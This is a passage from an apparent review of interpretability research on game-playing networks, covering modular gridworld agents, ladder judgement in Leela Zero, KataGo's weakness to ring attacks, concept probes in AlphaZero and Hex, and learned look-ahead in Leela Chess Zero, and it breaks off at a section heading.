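EleutherAI concluded that people should design agents with interpretability in mind from the start. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) did this in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* by changing how the network trains. Their agents move through tiny MiniGrid worlds, either to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles or to reach the correct one of two keys. The agents receive each object's coordinates instead of an image, and the policy network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

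The researchers gave every neuron a position on a plane, with neighboring layers one unit apart. They then added a penalty for each weight *w* connecting two neurons at distance *d*:

λ log((d − 0.95)|w| + 1)

A connection straight down to the next layer has a distance of 1, and the longest diagonal one has a distance of about 1.41. For a weight of 1, the penalty is nearly eight times as large for the diagonal connection. The penalty therefore encourages few, short connections. Training also occasionally swaps the positions of neurons in the same layer if that lowers the total penalty, so neurons that work together end up close to each other. Finally, the researchers removed the smallest weights and trained the rest without the penalty.

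As the penalty increased, the network separated into modules. One connected horizontal coordinates to the left and right moves, and another connected vertical coordinates to up and down. In a three-dimensional version, a third module handled forward and backward. The researchers adapted an algorithm for finding communities in networks to layered networks, and it could identify the modules automatically. The same structure appeared in further training runs on the obstacle tasks.

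Soligo and colleagues tested the modules by changing their weights and running 10,000 episodes. Setting every parameter in one module to −50, which should disable it, reduced up and down moves by 95% in the key task. Disabling a module in the three-dimensional task reduced forward and backward moves by 83%. The modules were less separate in a less heavily penalized network, where disabling one reduced up and down moves by 91% but disabling the other reduced left and right moves by only 42%.

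Disabling the neurons connected to a move made that move rare, which is not very surprising. In the obstacle tasks, the agent's remaining moves were no more likely to end in failure, so the intact modules were still steering properly. This is better evidence that the modules are independent. Reversing the sign of a module's weights made the agent move along the right axis in the wrong direction. In the key task, up and down moves normally led to 37 successes for each failure, but after the reversal they led to 103 failures for each success.

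This is solid second-grade evidence, and it approaches the third grade because the networks are small enough to see which coordinates feed into which moves. It shows that training can produce separate modules, but ordinary agents may not have them. Modules were much less isolated in the networks trained without the penalty, and the maze agent's goal channels overlap and are redundant.

The penalty also lowered the agents' average return, which had fallen by 11.4% in the flat obstacle task, 12.5% in the three-dimensional one and 0.8% in the key task at the point where modules emerged. In the obstacle tasks, stronger penalties made the networks rely more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles. The networks therefore became easier to interpret partly because they were doing a simpler job. No other group appears to have repeated the experiments on modules.

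The same training did expose a flaw in a Pong agent. Its network formed a single module, since the paddle moves along only one axis, and kept strong connections to the opponent's position. The opponent always follows the ball, so its position indicates where the ball is, but an agent that relies on it could fail against an opponent that plays differently. Delfosse and colleagues had already found this dependence in Pong agents of another design. When Soligo and colleagues removed the opponent's position from the input and retrained the agent, it played almost as well.

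## How do Go networks judge ladders and surrounded groups?

Go networks are far larger than the gridworld agents, but each of their channels has the same layout as the board, so researchers can compare a channel's value at each point with the stones there. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid. Neighboring stones of one color form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. Players may also pass, and whoever occupies and surrounds more of the board wins.

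A ladder is a forced sequence in which the attacker leaves a group with one liberty, the defender adds a stone to get two, and the attacker fills one of them. These moves repeat diagonally and can run across the whole board. At the edge, the defender runs out of liberties and loses every stone in the chain. But if another of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, already lies on the path, the group connects to it and escapes. Human players judge a ladder by following its path in their heads, so ladders are a natural place to look for search inside a network.

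### Terms from human commentary

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, collected about 10,000 games in which volunteer reviewers had commented on the moves. They trained linear probes to predict from a network's activations which of 30 Go terms the comment on a position used. They probed two networks, one trained to imitate 228,000 recorded games and the other, ELF OpenGo, trained by self-play like AlphaZero. They also wrote rules to detect four board patterns (cuts, eyes, ladders and walls) and trained probes to predict them.

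Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random position with the term above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The pattern probes averaged 0.96 on the imitation network and 0.98 on ELF OpenGo, and did best in the early layers. The term probes averaged only 0.68 and 0.70, and did best in the middle and later layers. Tomlin and colleagues infer that the later layers encode abstractions similar to those in the comments.

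This is first-grade evidence, and not very strong. The word "opponents", which the researchers included as a control, scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than most of the Go terms. A word can evidently be predictable because reviewers use it in certain positions, even if the network has no matching concept. The terms were easier to predict from the imitation network than from an untrained copy, but they don't report that comparison for ELF OpenGo.

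In both networks, ladders were the hardest of the four patterns to decode. The rule for ladders marks any point where a group with one liberty can extend to exactly two. It does not check whether the chase would succeed, so these probes can't show whether a network can read a ladder to its end.

### Where Leela Zero stores its moves

Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, studied how the network in Leela Zero judges whether a ladder works. Leela Zero is an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. Its network receives only the stones on the board over the last eight time steps and the color of the player to move, so it had to learn about ladders in training. KataGo, a stronger open-source program, would have been a poor choice because its input already marks the moves that catch the opponent in a ladder (Wu, 2020, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*).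 The study covers the network alone, without the tree search that normally runs on top of it.

The network has 40 layers of 256 channels, and each layer adds its result to what it received:

new activations = ReLU(old activations + layer's output)

Apart from the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, this works like the residual stream of a transformer, so Du could use a version of the logit lens, which researchers have also applied to a chess transformer. On two example boards, the moves that stood out at layer 10 were already roughly the final favorites, but the output was noisy and did not come close to the final policy until after layer 30.

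The lens works here because information about a point mostly stays at that point and in the same channel while later layers refine it. Some channels represent one player's stones throughout the network. Channel 166 resembles the policy, and even in the first layer it is active only at empty points.

Passing does not correspond to a point on the board, so the network must store the value of a pass elsewhere. Du found where by reading the weights of the policy head, which combines the 256 channels into two 19×19 grids and computes every move's score from them. One grid's information is shifted down by one row, which leaves the top row free, and the score for passing comes mainly from that row. The other grid contributes a little, mostly through its third row from the bottom.

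This led to the prediction that the network would be more likely to pass in a position with attractive moves on that row. Du built such a position and rotated it to make four boards that are equivalent in Go. The board with the attractive moves on the third row from the bottom had two to three times the pass probability of the others. Few other studies of trained agents have used the weights to predict a previously unseen quirk in behavior. It is still unknown how the earlier layers compute whether passing is a good move.

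Leela Zero's value head takes evidence for winning from one set of board points and evidence for losing from another. The two sets form checkerboards offset by one column. In image networks, checkerboard patterns usually come from layers that skip or pool pixels, but Leela Zero has no such layers, and its patterns remain unexplained.

### One channel for ladder breakers

For the ladder experiment, Du generated 50 pairs of boards, with the attacker to move, that differed only in whether there was a ladder breaker. The network distinguished between the two kinds of board, giving continuation of the ladder an average log-probability of −0.925 (a probability of 39.7%) without a breaker and −3.375 (3.4%) with one.

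To find which components carry the difference, Du patched activations from the board with a breaker into the run on the board without one, and measured

effect = (patched − no breaker) / (breaker − no breaker)

where each term is the log-probability of the ladder move. Copying a single channel, number 118, in the first five layers had an effect of 79.9%. That is equivalent to lowering the probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%, which would lower it only to about 27%.

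Each layer contains two 3×3 convolutions, so information can move at most two points per layer. On one example board, the breaker was too far away to affect the ladder move before layer 4 (counting from 0), and by layer 4 channel 118 already differed sharply between the two boards. Du noticed channels that seemed to play out the ladder, but they had no causal role in the judgment. Du concludes that Leela Zero judges ladders using simple heuristics rather than internal search.

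That seems right for the ladders in the experiment. But information can travel only about ten points across the board in five layers, so at that stage channel 118 can't contain anything about a breaker on the far side. The experiment used only two starting lengths for the ladder, because the network was much worse at judging shorter and longer ones. If the network can judge long ladders at all, it must use later layers to do so.

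Channel 118 also does not detect ladders. When Du moved one of the attacker's stones so that there was no longer a ladder, the policy changed completely but the channel barely did. It may only register a defending stone somewhere along the diagonal, in which case other parts of the network must detect the ladder. The channel is used only for ladders that run from upper right to lower left. A convolutional network has to learn each direction separately, and two researchers who worked on the project, Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver Hayman, found what appear to be similar early channels for the other three directions.

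Du then used path patching, which copies activations only along chosen connections, to try to trace where channel 118 gets its information. This picked out 154 channel-layer combinations, but patching the paths through all of them had an effect of just 31.5%. After the first five layers, the route to the output spreads across much of the network. Du decided that a complete circuit would be too big to compute and too complicated to mean much.

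The result is strong second-grade evidence for a narrow claim. Nobody has identified the kernels that detect the ladder breaker, and nobody seems to have published an attempt to repeat the experiment on another Go network.

### KataGo's weakness to rings

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) discovered KataGo's best-known weakness without examining its internals. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, they trained an adversary to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. Their first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. After they blocked this, a second one found the cyclic attack, in which the adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, usually around a small enemy group, and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its winning chance at more than 99% for most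 of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

The adversary loses to human amateurs, so its wins against KataGo come from exploiting a specific flaw. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

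In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from positions with rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but further training enabled it to win again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) repeated this retraining against later versions in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* In the table, visits are the number of simulations that KataGo's tree search runs per move. Each version from 2023 on faces an adversary retrained to beat the defended networks.

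| KataGo network | Visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the defense | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 2022, before the defense | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

For comparison, Wang and colleagues estimate that the 2022 network is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which KataGo and the adversary took turns training against each other. The final adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Each version of KataGo learned to beat the rings it had trained on but not slight variants, which human players find about equally easy to handle. This suggests that the network learned to recognize particular rings but not to judge rings in general.

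### Does the network miscount liberties?

David Wu, who created KataGo, offered an explanation in a 2023 discussion on the forum LessWrong. Wu suggests that the network counts a group's liberties by passing subtotals from stone to stone, with each stone adding its own:

count passed on = own liberties + count received

In a line of stones or a branching group, the subtotals stop at the ends, so the total is correct. A ring has no ends, so the count can keep going round and include the same liberties again. If a ring has 20 stones and 2 liberties, and the count moves one stone per step, it reaches the correct total of 2 after 20 steps, but after 40 steps it has counted each liberty twice and reached 4. To avoid this, the network would have to record which stones it had already counted. Large rings in danger of capture probably occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so training would do little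 to teach the network this.

The main evidence is that the error disappeared when Wu edited positions to break the ring but keep the group inside it surrounded. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo also badly misjudged positions with rings. These results show that the ring matters, but not that the network is counting liberties. Wu was more than 70% confident in the general idea but said that it had no explicit confirmation.

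A miscount of liberties is unlikely to be the whole explanation, at least for KataGo. Its input marks every stone whose group has one, two or three liberties, so the network receives the correct count when a ring is close to capture. Yet the network's value estimate often stays high until almost the last move. The same kind of loop could make the network count one eye several times. Since groups with two eyes are safe, that would better explain the extreme confidence.

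Wu also thought that convolutions contributed to the weakness, because they pass information only between neighboring points. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program built on a vision transformer, which can pass information between any two parts of the board in a single layer. A retrained cyclic adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The weakness therefore does not require convolutions. The transformer could still have learned a similar shortcut, since rings were presumably as rare in its training games.

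The only published study of KataGo's internals on this problem is a brief comparison of activations. Wang and colleagues took positions with a ring and changed them slightly to break it, in one example by altering a single stone. A few channels at layer 26 differed clearly between the two versions, and there was no comparable difference in earlier layers. The same channels differed between the original network and one trained to resist the attack. A difference this late fits the hypothesis, because a count passed along a large ring would need many layers to get round, but it is equally consistent with the network deciding late whether a group is safe.

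The comparison involved no intervention. Copying those channels from the broken ring into the intact one would show whether they cause the mistaken value estimate, and probing them for the number of liberties and eyes would help show what they contain. No published study appears to have done either, so the mechanism behind this well-established weakness is still a conjecture.

### Interactions between stones

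Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, tried to break KataGo's value estimate down into patterns that human players could learn from. They converted white's estimated chance of winning into log-odds, chose ten stones on a board, and computed how the estimate changed as they removed different combinations. For two stones A and B, the interaction is

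I(A, B) = v(A and B) − v(A only) − v(B only) + v(neither)

If the four values are 1.0, 0.2, 0.3 and 0, the interaction is 0.5, which is how much the pair adds beyond what each stone contributes alone. The method also fits OR interactions, which apply if any stone in a set is present.

Between 80% and 85% of the interactions had negligible effects, which Zhou and colleagues take as confirmation that the network encodes few interactions. But ten stones have 1,024 subsets, so even 15% is more than 150 interactions, and many of the important ones involved a large number of stones. The fitting procedure also favors solutions in which few effects are large. Ten stones are too few to cover most of the rings in the cyclic attack.

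The method also uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so two networks whose value outputs matched on every board would produce the same interactions, even if one counted liberties and the other counted eyes.

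## Which chess concepts does AlphaZero's network encode?

Researchers who probed Go networks for human concepts took most of their labels from players' comments. Chess offers better labels, because conventional engines contain hand-written formulas for concepts such as king safety that a program can apply to any position. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues used such formulas in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) to look for human concepts in a network that had learned entirely from self-play.

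The network has 20 blocks of convolutional layers. Each block outputs 256 channels of 8×8 activations, or 16,384 in total. McGrath and colleagues studied the network without AlphaZero's tree search.

### What, when and where

Some of the concepts were terms in the scoring formula of the engine Stockfish 8, such as material, mobility and threats. The researchers wrote another 116, such as whether a pawn is pinned to the king. For each concept, they fitted a separate linear probe to every block of the network at many points in AlphaZero's training, using 50,000 to 100,000 positions from human games. A penalty on large weights limited each probe to a small share of the activations.

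A yes-or-no concept scores 0 at 50% accuracy and 1 at 100%. A numerical concept scores

r² = 1 − (probe's squared error) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

so a probe with a quarter of the error of guessing the average scores 0.75. Plotting a concept's scores by depth and training step shows where in the network it becomes readable, and when. The plot also contains two baselines, because at depth zero the probe reads the raw board, and at step zero it reads a network with random weights.

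A probe for Stockfish's total score has a low r² on the raw board and throughout the untrained network, but from 64,000 training steps onwards its r² exceeds 0.75 by the tenth block. The number of pieces a player has is easy to predict from the raw board and from every block at every stage of training, so a high r² for piece count is not evidence of what the network has learned.

The difference between the two players' piece counts is an exact weighted sum of the input, yet the probes could predict it only after the network was trained. McGrath and colleagues attribute this to the sparsity penalty, which limits how much of the board a probe can use. Probe accuracy can therefore rise above the raw-board baseline because the network encodes a quantity in fewer activations, even if it has computed nothing new.

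Linear probes began to detect many concepts around step 32,000 of a million training steps, and probe scores typically leveled off by about the tenth block. A second training run gave similar plots. Scores for threats and material imbalance peaked in an early block and then fell. The network may use these quantities in intermediate steps and discard them, or it may store them in a form that a linear probe can't read. Studies that look only at the last hidden layer, like the early maps of Atari networks, would miss these quantities.

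### Threats and exchanges

A probe can detect from the network's activations whether the opponent is threatening checkmate in one move. The probe's score rises with depth throughout the network, and McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network itself looks at least one move ahead. But a network could recognize a mating pattern without representing the move that completes it, and the probe does not show that the threat affects the network's choice of move. Later work on Leela Chess Zero probed for future moves directly.

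The probe trained to predict Stockfish's total score apparently picked up AlphaZero's own evaluation, which usually agrees with Stockfish's. The researchers examined the worst 0.05% of the probe's predictions, or about 15 positions. In 12 of these, the probe favored White more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for a capture that is about to happen, because Stockfish's search plays out the exchange before applying the formula. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to allow for the capture.

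To find features outside their list, McGrath and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorization, as Hilton and colleagues had done for CoinRun, and extracted 36 features from each block. A few of the early ones are easy to interpret. One in the first block marks diagonal moves towards the upper right, but only up to three squares, since information needs several layers to cross the board. Another in the third block counts how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square. Most features in the later blocks remain unexplained. McGrath and colleagues say that even the clear interpretations need a quantitative test, ideally one that changes the input.

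### From encoding to use

All of this evidence is correlational and does not establish causation, a limitation that McGrath and colleagues acknowledge in the version of their paper published in 2022. A probe may pick up something that merely accompanies the concept, and chess concepts are hard to change one at a time. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from check, moving the queen to safety exposes the king.

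The researchers did relate concepts to the network's value estimate, by fitting

predicted value = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

where each *c* is the value of a concept, each *w* is its fitted weight, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. When the concepts were differences in the number of pawns, knights and so on, the weights approached the conventional piece values after 128,000 steps. Among Stockfish's terms, material began to matter at 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from 32,000.

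Before seeing these results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, reached similar conclusions from samples of games between successive versions. He thought that the version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 because it evaluated material better, and that the main improvement by 64,000 was in king safety. His assessment supports the order in which the concepts began to affect play. But the fitted weights would be the same even if the network computed its value estimate without using any of the activations that the probes read.

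Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, intervened on the activations. They found directions for known strategic themes, each with 100 puzzles, and pushed AlphaZero's activations along them:

new activations = (1 − α) × old activations + αβ × direction

with the direction scaled to the same length as the old activations. The network then solved more of the puzzles, and the directions that best identified their theme on unseen positions helped the most. This is second-grade evidence, but it has a weakness. The researchers set β to 0.01, so when α is 0.1 the old activations shrink by 10% while the added vector is only 0.1% as long as they were. Much of the effect could come from the shrinking, and testing that alone would be a useful control.

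### Comparing probes with play in Hex

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) tested the same concepts with probes and in play, using an AlphaZero agent for the board game Hex. Players take turns filling cells on a 9×9 board of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite edges. The concepts are nine patterns from strategy guides. The simplest is the bridge, two stones of one color that share two empty neighboring cells. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player fills the other to connect the stones.

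For each pattern, the researchers generated 2,500 boards with and without it and trained probes on every layer. As a control, they rearranged the cells in the same way on every board, which keeps all the information but destroys the patterns, and trained new probes. By this standard, the agent's network represented most of the patterns well. Patterns that could win the game at once were most readable in the last layers, and those that mattered only in the long run in the middle layers.

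The tests of the agent's play used 100 boards per pattern, on which the agent would lose unless it responded correctly to the opponent's moves. By the end of training, the agent could use all the connecting patterns to win. It did worse with dead cells, which can't affect the result whichever player fills them, and it still played in them in 25% of the tests. The probes for dead cells were also less accurate. However, wasting a move in a decided game doesn't change the result, so training gave the agent little incentive to avoid these cells.

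The agent's play began to improve before the probes' accuracy did. Lovering and colleagues infer that the tree search discovers a concept first and the network learns it later, when it trains to match the search. But the search's early success is weak evidence that it discovered a concept, because a search can calculate the winning reply to a forcing move without any concept of a bridge. Lovering and colleagues also point out that the agent could pass all the tests on connecting patterns by blocking whatever chain the opponent is about to finish. They did not check whether the agent makes mistakes on the same boards as the probe, and they did not change any activations.

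The Hex network receives the board as a plain list of cells, so it had to learn which cells are neighbors. Lovering and colleagues compared the first-layer weights for each pair of cells and found that, late in training, the cells with the most similar weights were neighbors on the board.

### Looking for concepts without names

Probes can only find concepts that someone has thought to label. Schut and colleagues also tried to find new ones. They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength preferred different moves, and compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected. They then looked for a direction *v* in the activations that satisfies

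v · (activations in the chosen line) ≥ v · (activations in the rejected line)

at every step, and took the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights. (Some further condition has to exclude v = 0, which always satisfies the inequality.) For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

For example, suppose a layer has two activations. In the chosen line, they are (3, 1) at the first step and (4, 2) at the second. In the rejected line, they are (1, 1) and then (2, 5). The direction (1, 0) qualifies, because 3 exceeds 1 and 4 exceeds 2. The direction (0, 1) fails at the second step, because 2 is less than 5.

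In a layer with 16,384 activations, some direction will separate almost any small set of lines of play, so finding one is not evidence of a concept. The researchers therefore filtered the candidate directions in two ways.

They first tested whether each candidate concept could be taught to an earlier version of the network. For each candidate, they collected other positions that fit the same direction, and chose as the student a version that agreed with the final network on the best move in fewer than 20% of those positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Students trained this way improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

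The researchers then tested whether the remaining candidates were novel. They recorded activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and found a set of basis directions for each group. They kept a candidate only if AlphaZero's set could reconstruct it more accurately than the human set, however many basis directions they used. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. A candidate can pass this test even if grandmasters know the idea but seldom play it.

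In one puzzle from a concept that passed both filters, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked a pawn advance, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn advance weakened the opponent's king enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. Schut and colleagues admit that it is not obvious what this puzzle has in common with the others for that concept.

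The filters show that the positions share something a network can learn, but not that AlphaZero uses the direction to choose its moves. The experiment that pushed activations along a direction tested known themes but none of these new ones.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The version published in 2025 gives the full scores from a study in which four grandmasters, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, tried to learn these concepts. Each player first tried to find the best move in puzzles from three or four concepts, normally four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles from the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned each puzzle to the first or last stage and never told the players which concept it belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

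| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, since the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for any whole-number changes that fit these counts. A sign test is also less conclusive, because if gains and losses were equally likely, the ten concepts whose scores changed would split 8–2 or more unevenly about 11% of the time.

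The larger problem is that the study had no comparison group. The new puzzles rule out memorized answers, but after studying a dozen of AlphaZero's lines, a player may simply expect quiet, counterintuitive moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, although they think players this experienced are less susceptible to it. One reason to take it seriously is that training their student networks on one concept's positions also improved the networks' play in random positions. Having some grandmasters study AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions would have separated this effect from learning the concepts.

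The study therefore shows that four elite players agreed with AlphaZero more often after seeing its analysis, but it does not show that they learned the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues call the study only a proof of concept.

### Contrastive sparse autoencoders

Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, extended the comparison of chosen and rejected lines to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero. Instead of looking for one direction at a time, the method trains a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a starting position together with those of a later position from either line. It divides the features into a common group *c* and a contrasting group *d*, and adds this penalty to the usual training loss:

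‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁

Here + marks the chosen line, − marks the rejected one, and ⊙ is elementwise multiplication. The penalty is lower when the common features are equal in both lines and when no contrasting feature is active in both.

Poupart then tested whether a linear probe could tell from the features which line a position came from. The probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.566 with the contrasting features and 0.537 with the common ones. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if the two kinds of line were equally frequent, so the contrasting features carried little information about which line the search had chosen, and only slightly more than the common ones did. Grouping positions by either set of features also did not clearly separate the two kinds of line.

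Poupart hand-picked the features to interpret, such as one for protecting pieces and one for threats by rooks, by looking at the positions that activated them most. Poupart did not report testing whether changing a feature changed Leela's move, so the evidence that these features represent plans is weak even by the standard of the first grade.

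## Does Leela Chess Zero look ahead without search?

Poupart's autoencoders gave little sign that the network in Leela Chess Zero represents plans. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked more specifically for the moves that Leela will play later in a line. They switched off the tree search that normally runs on top of the network, so Leela chose each move in a single pass. It still plays well that way. A bot that runs a slightly smaller Leela network without search has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far above most amateurs but below the best human players.

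Three claims about the network are easily confused. The weakest is that its activations represent future moves, so that a probe can read them. Look-ahead also requires the network to use those representations to choose its present move. Search further requires it to generate several continuations, compare them and choose among them. Jenner and colleagues claim look-ahead but not search. In a LessWrong post with the same title as the paper, Jenner (2024) describes how a network could look ahead without searching. It might follow a single promising line and, if the line turned out badly, fall back on a safe-looking move whose consequences it never examined.

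### The network

Leela's transformer has 15 layers with 24 attention heads each, and 109 million parameters. It represents each of the 64 squares with a vector of 768 numbers, and each head's attention pattern has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, one for each pair of sending and receiving squares. The network computes a move's score from only two of the 64 final vectors, those for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands, called the target square. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also keep information about later moves on the squares involved in them.

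The network learned to predict the results of tree searches run by an earlier version of Leela. Its input includes, for each square, the squares that some piece could reach from there in one move, so it did not have to learn from games alone how the pieces move. The original network also takes in earlier board positions. Jenner and colleagues trained it further to work from the current board alone, because they planned to alter positions and would otherwise have had to invent a matching history for each one. The adapted network played as well as the original.

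### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

A network can find the best move without looking ahead when that move looks natural, so the researchers wanted positions where it was unlikely to do so. They started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a recorded principal variation. A move here means one turn by one player, so the third move is the starting player's second.

In the paper's main example, White moves a knight to g6, giving check to the king on h8. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, which opens the file in front of the king. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. Without the rook move, White would just have lost a knight.

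To find more puzzles like this, the researchers used a much smaller Leela network called Little Demon 2, which has 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

- Little Demon 2 gave none of the solver's moves more than 10% probability, so the puzzle was hard.
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%, so there was a known line to look for inside it.
- Little Demon 2 gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the third move did not depend on which reply the opponent chose.

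About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set. Sacrifices are overrepresented among them. In 83% of them, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece that just moved there. Jenner reports, as an informal observation, that the mechanisms the team found are much less common in random positions. The experiments therefore test Leela in hard tactical positions, which are a minority of those it faces in a normal game.

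Keeping only the puzzles that Leela solves could also have biased the results. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) repeated the main tests on puzzles that Leela fails to solve and found similar patterns, with somewhat smaller effects.

### Reading the third move

To see whether the activations represent the third move, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe that scores every square *y* as a possible target for it:

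score of y = (U × vector at y) · (V × vector at first move's target)

*U* and *V* are learned matrices, and softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. The probe is bilinear, meaning the score is linear in each of the two vectors. In the example, it compares the vector at g6 with the vectors at all 64 squares, and it should give h4 the highest score. Another probe of the same form then predicts the square the piece comes from, d4.

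The researchers trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. Accuracy at finding the third move's target mostly rose with depth and peaked at 92% after layer 12. It was only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. Guessing a square at random would be right 1.6% of the time, so even the untrained network's vectors contain some useful information, perhaps just where the pieces stand and how they can move.

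Training clearly made the third move much easier to decode with a probe. But h4 is also an important square in the current position, because a rook can reach it and attack along the file from there. A network that had learned to mark important squares, without representing a sequence of moves, might also do well on this test. Probing Little Demon 2, which fails these puzzles, would have been a more demanding comparison than probing a network with random weights.

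In Filan's podcast interview *38.3 - Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner said he would be worried about any claim about the mechanism that rested on the probe alone. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often spoiled Leela's play, but random changes did similar damage. Edits to the cheese channels redirected the maze agent, but Jenner's team had no comparable result in which adding a vector from the probe made Leela choose a different move. The probe's evidence therefore stays at the first grade.

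### From h6 to h4 to g6

The evidence that Leela uses this information comes from changing it through activation patching. This method needs a second board for each puzzle that is almost the same but has a different best move. The researchers generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept candidates that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% but lowered the move's log-odds under Little Demon 2, a weaker network, by no more than 0.2. From these, they chose the one that changed Little Demon 2's output least. The change to the board therefore matters for a reason that the weaker network mostly does not detect.

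In the example, the altered square is h6. A piece there stands between h4 and the king, so the rook no longer gives checkmate and the sacrifice fails.

The researchers then copied the activations of one square at one layer from the run on the altered board into the run on the original board, and measured how far the log-odds of the knight move fell. In the early layers, the largest effect necessarily came from h6, the only square where the two inputs differ. In the late layers, it came from g6, because the network computes the knight move's score partly from that square. In the middle layers, it came from h4, which is empty on both boards. By then, the vector at h4 must contain information about the piece on h6 that is relevant to whether to move the knight.

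The same sequence appears in the averages over all puzzles. Patching the third move's target at layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the winning move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves, the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%. This comparison is strict because it uses the most important of those squares in each puzzle.

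These effects are averages, and individual puzzles vary a lot. Jenner told Filan that some show essentially no effect even after all the filtering. The team looked at some of these and could usually think of a reason, but he conceded that such explanations might not persuade readers.

Patching the target of the opponent's reply had little effect when it was a separate square. This looks odd if Leela works through the line move by move. Jenner and colleagues suggest that either the replies in these puzzles are mostly obvious or hiding the opponent's best reply does not make the first move any worse, but they aren't sure which.

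### One entry in an attention pattern

If information at h4 affects the decision at g6, some component has to carry it there. The researchers patched the output of each of the 360 attention heads in turn, and L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 attention entries carried information from the third move's target to the first move's target.

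They then set that single entry to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log-odds of the winning move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 entries to zero together had a much smaller effect. The single entry's effect is surprisingly large, given that the whole network computes about 1.5 million attention entries for each position.

However, up to 90% of the puzzles showed a smaller drop than that. Other heads may carry the same information as a backup. L12H12 also seems to be specialized. The result reversed in the 17% of puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move, with more damage from cutting the 4,095 other entries than from cutting the single entry.

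Nobody has traced why L12H12 attends to h4. Doing so is harder than usual in Leela because a small extra network, which uses information from the whole board, adds its output to every head's attention scores.

### Heads that follow the pieces

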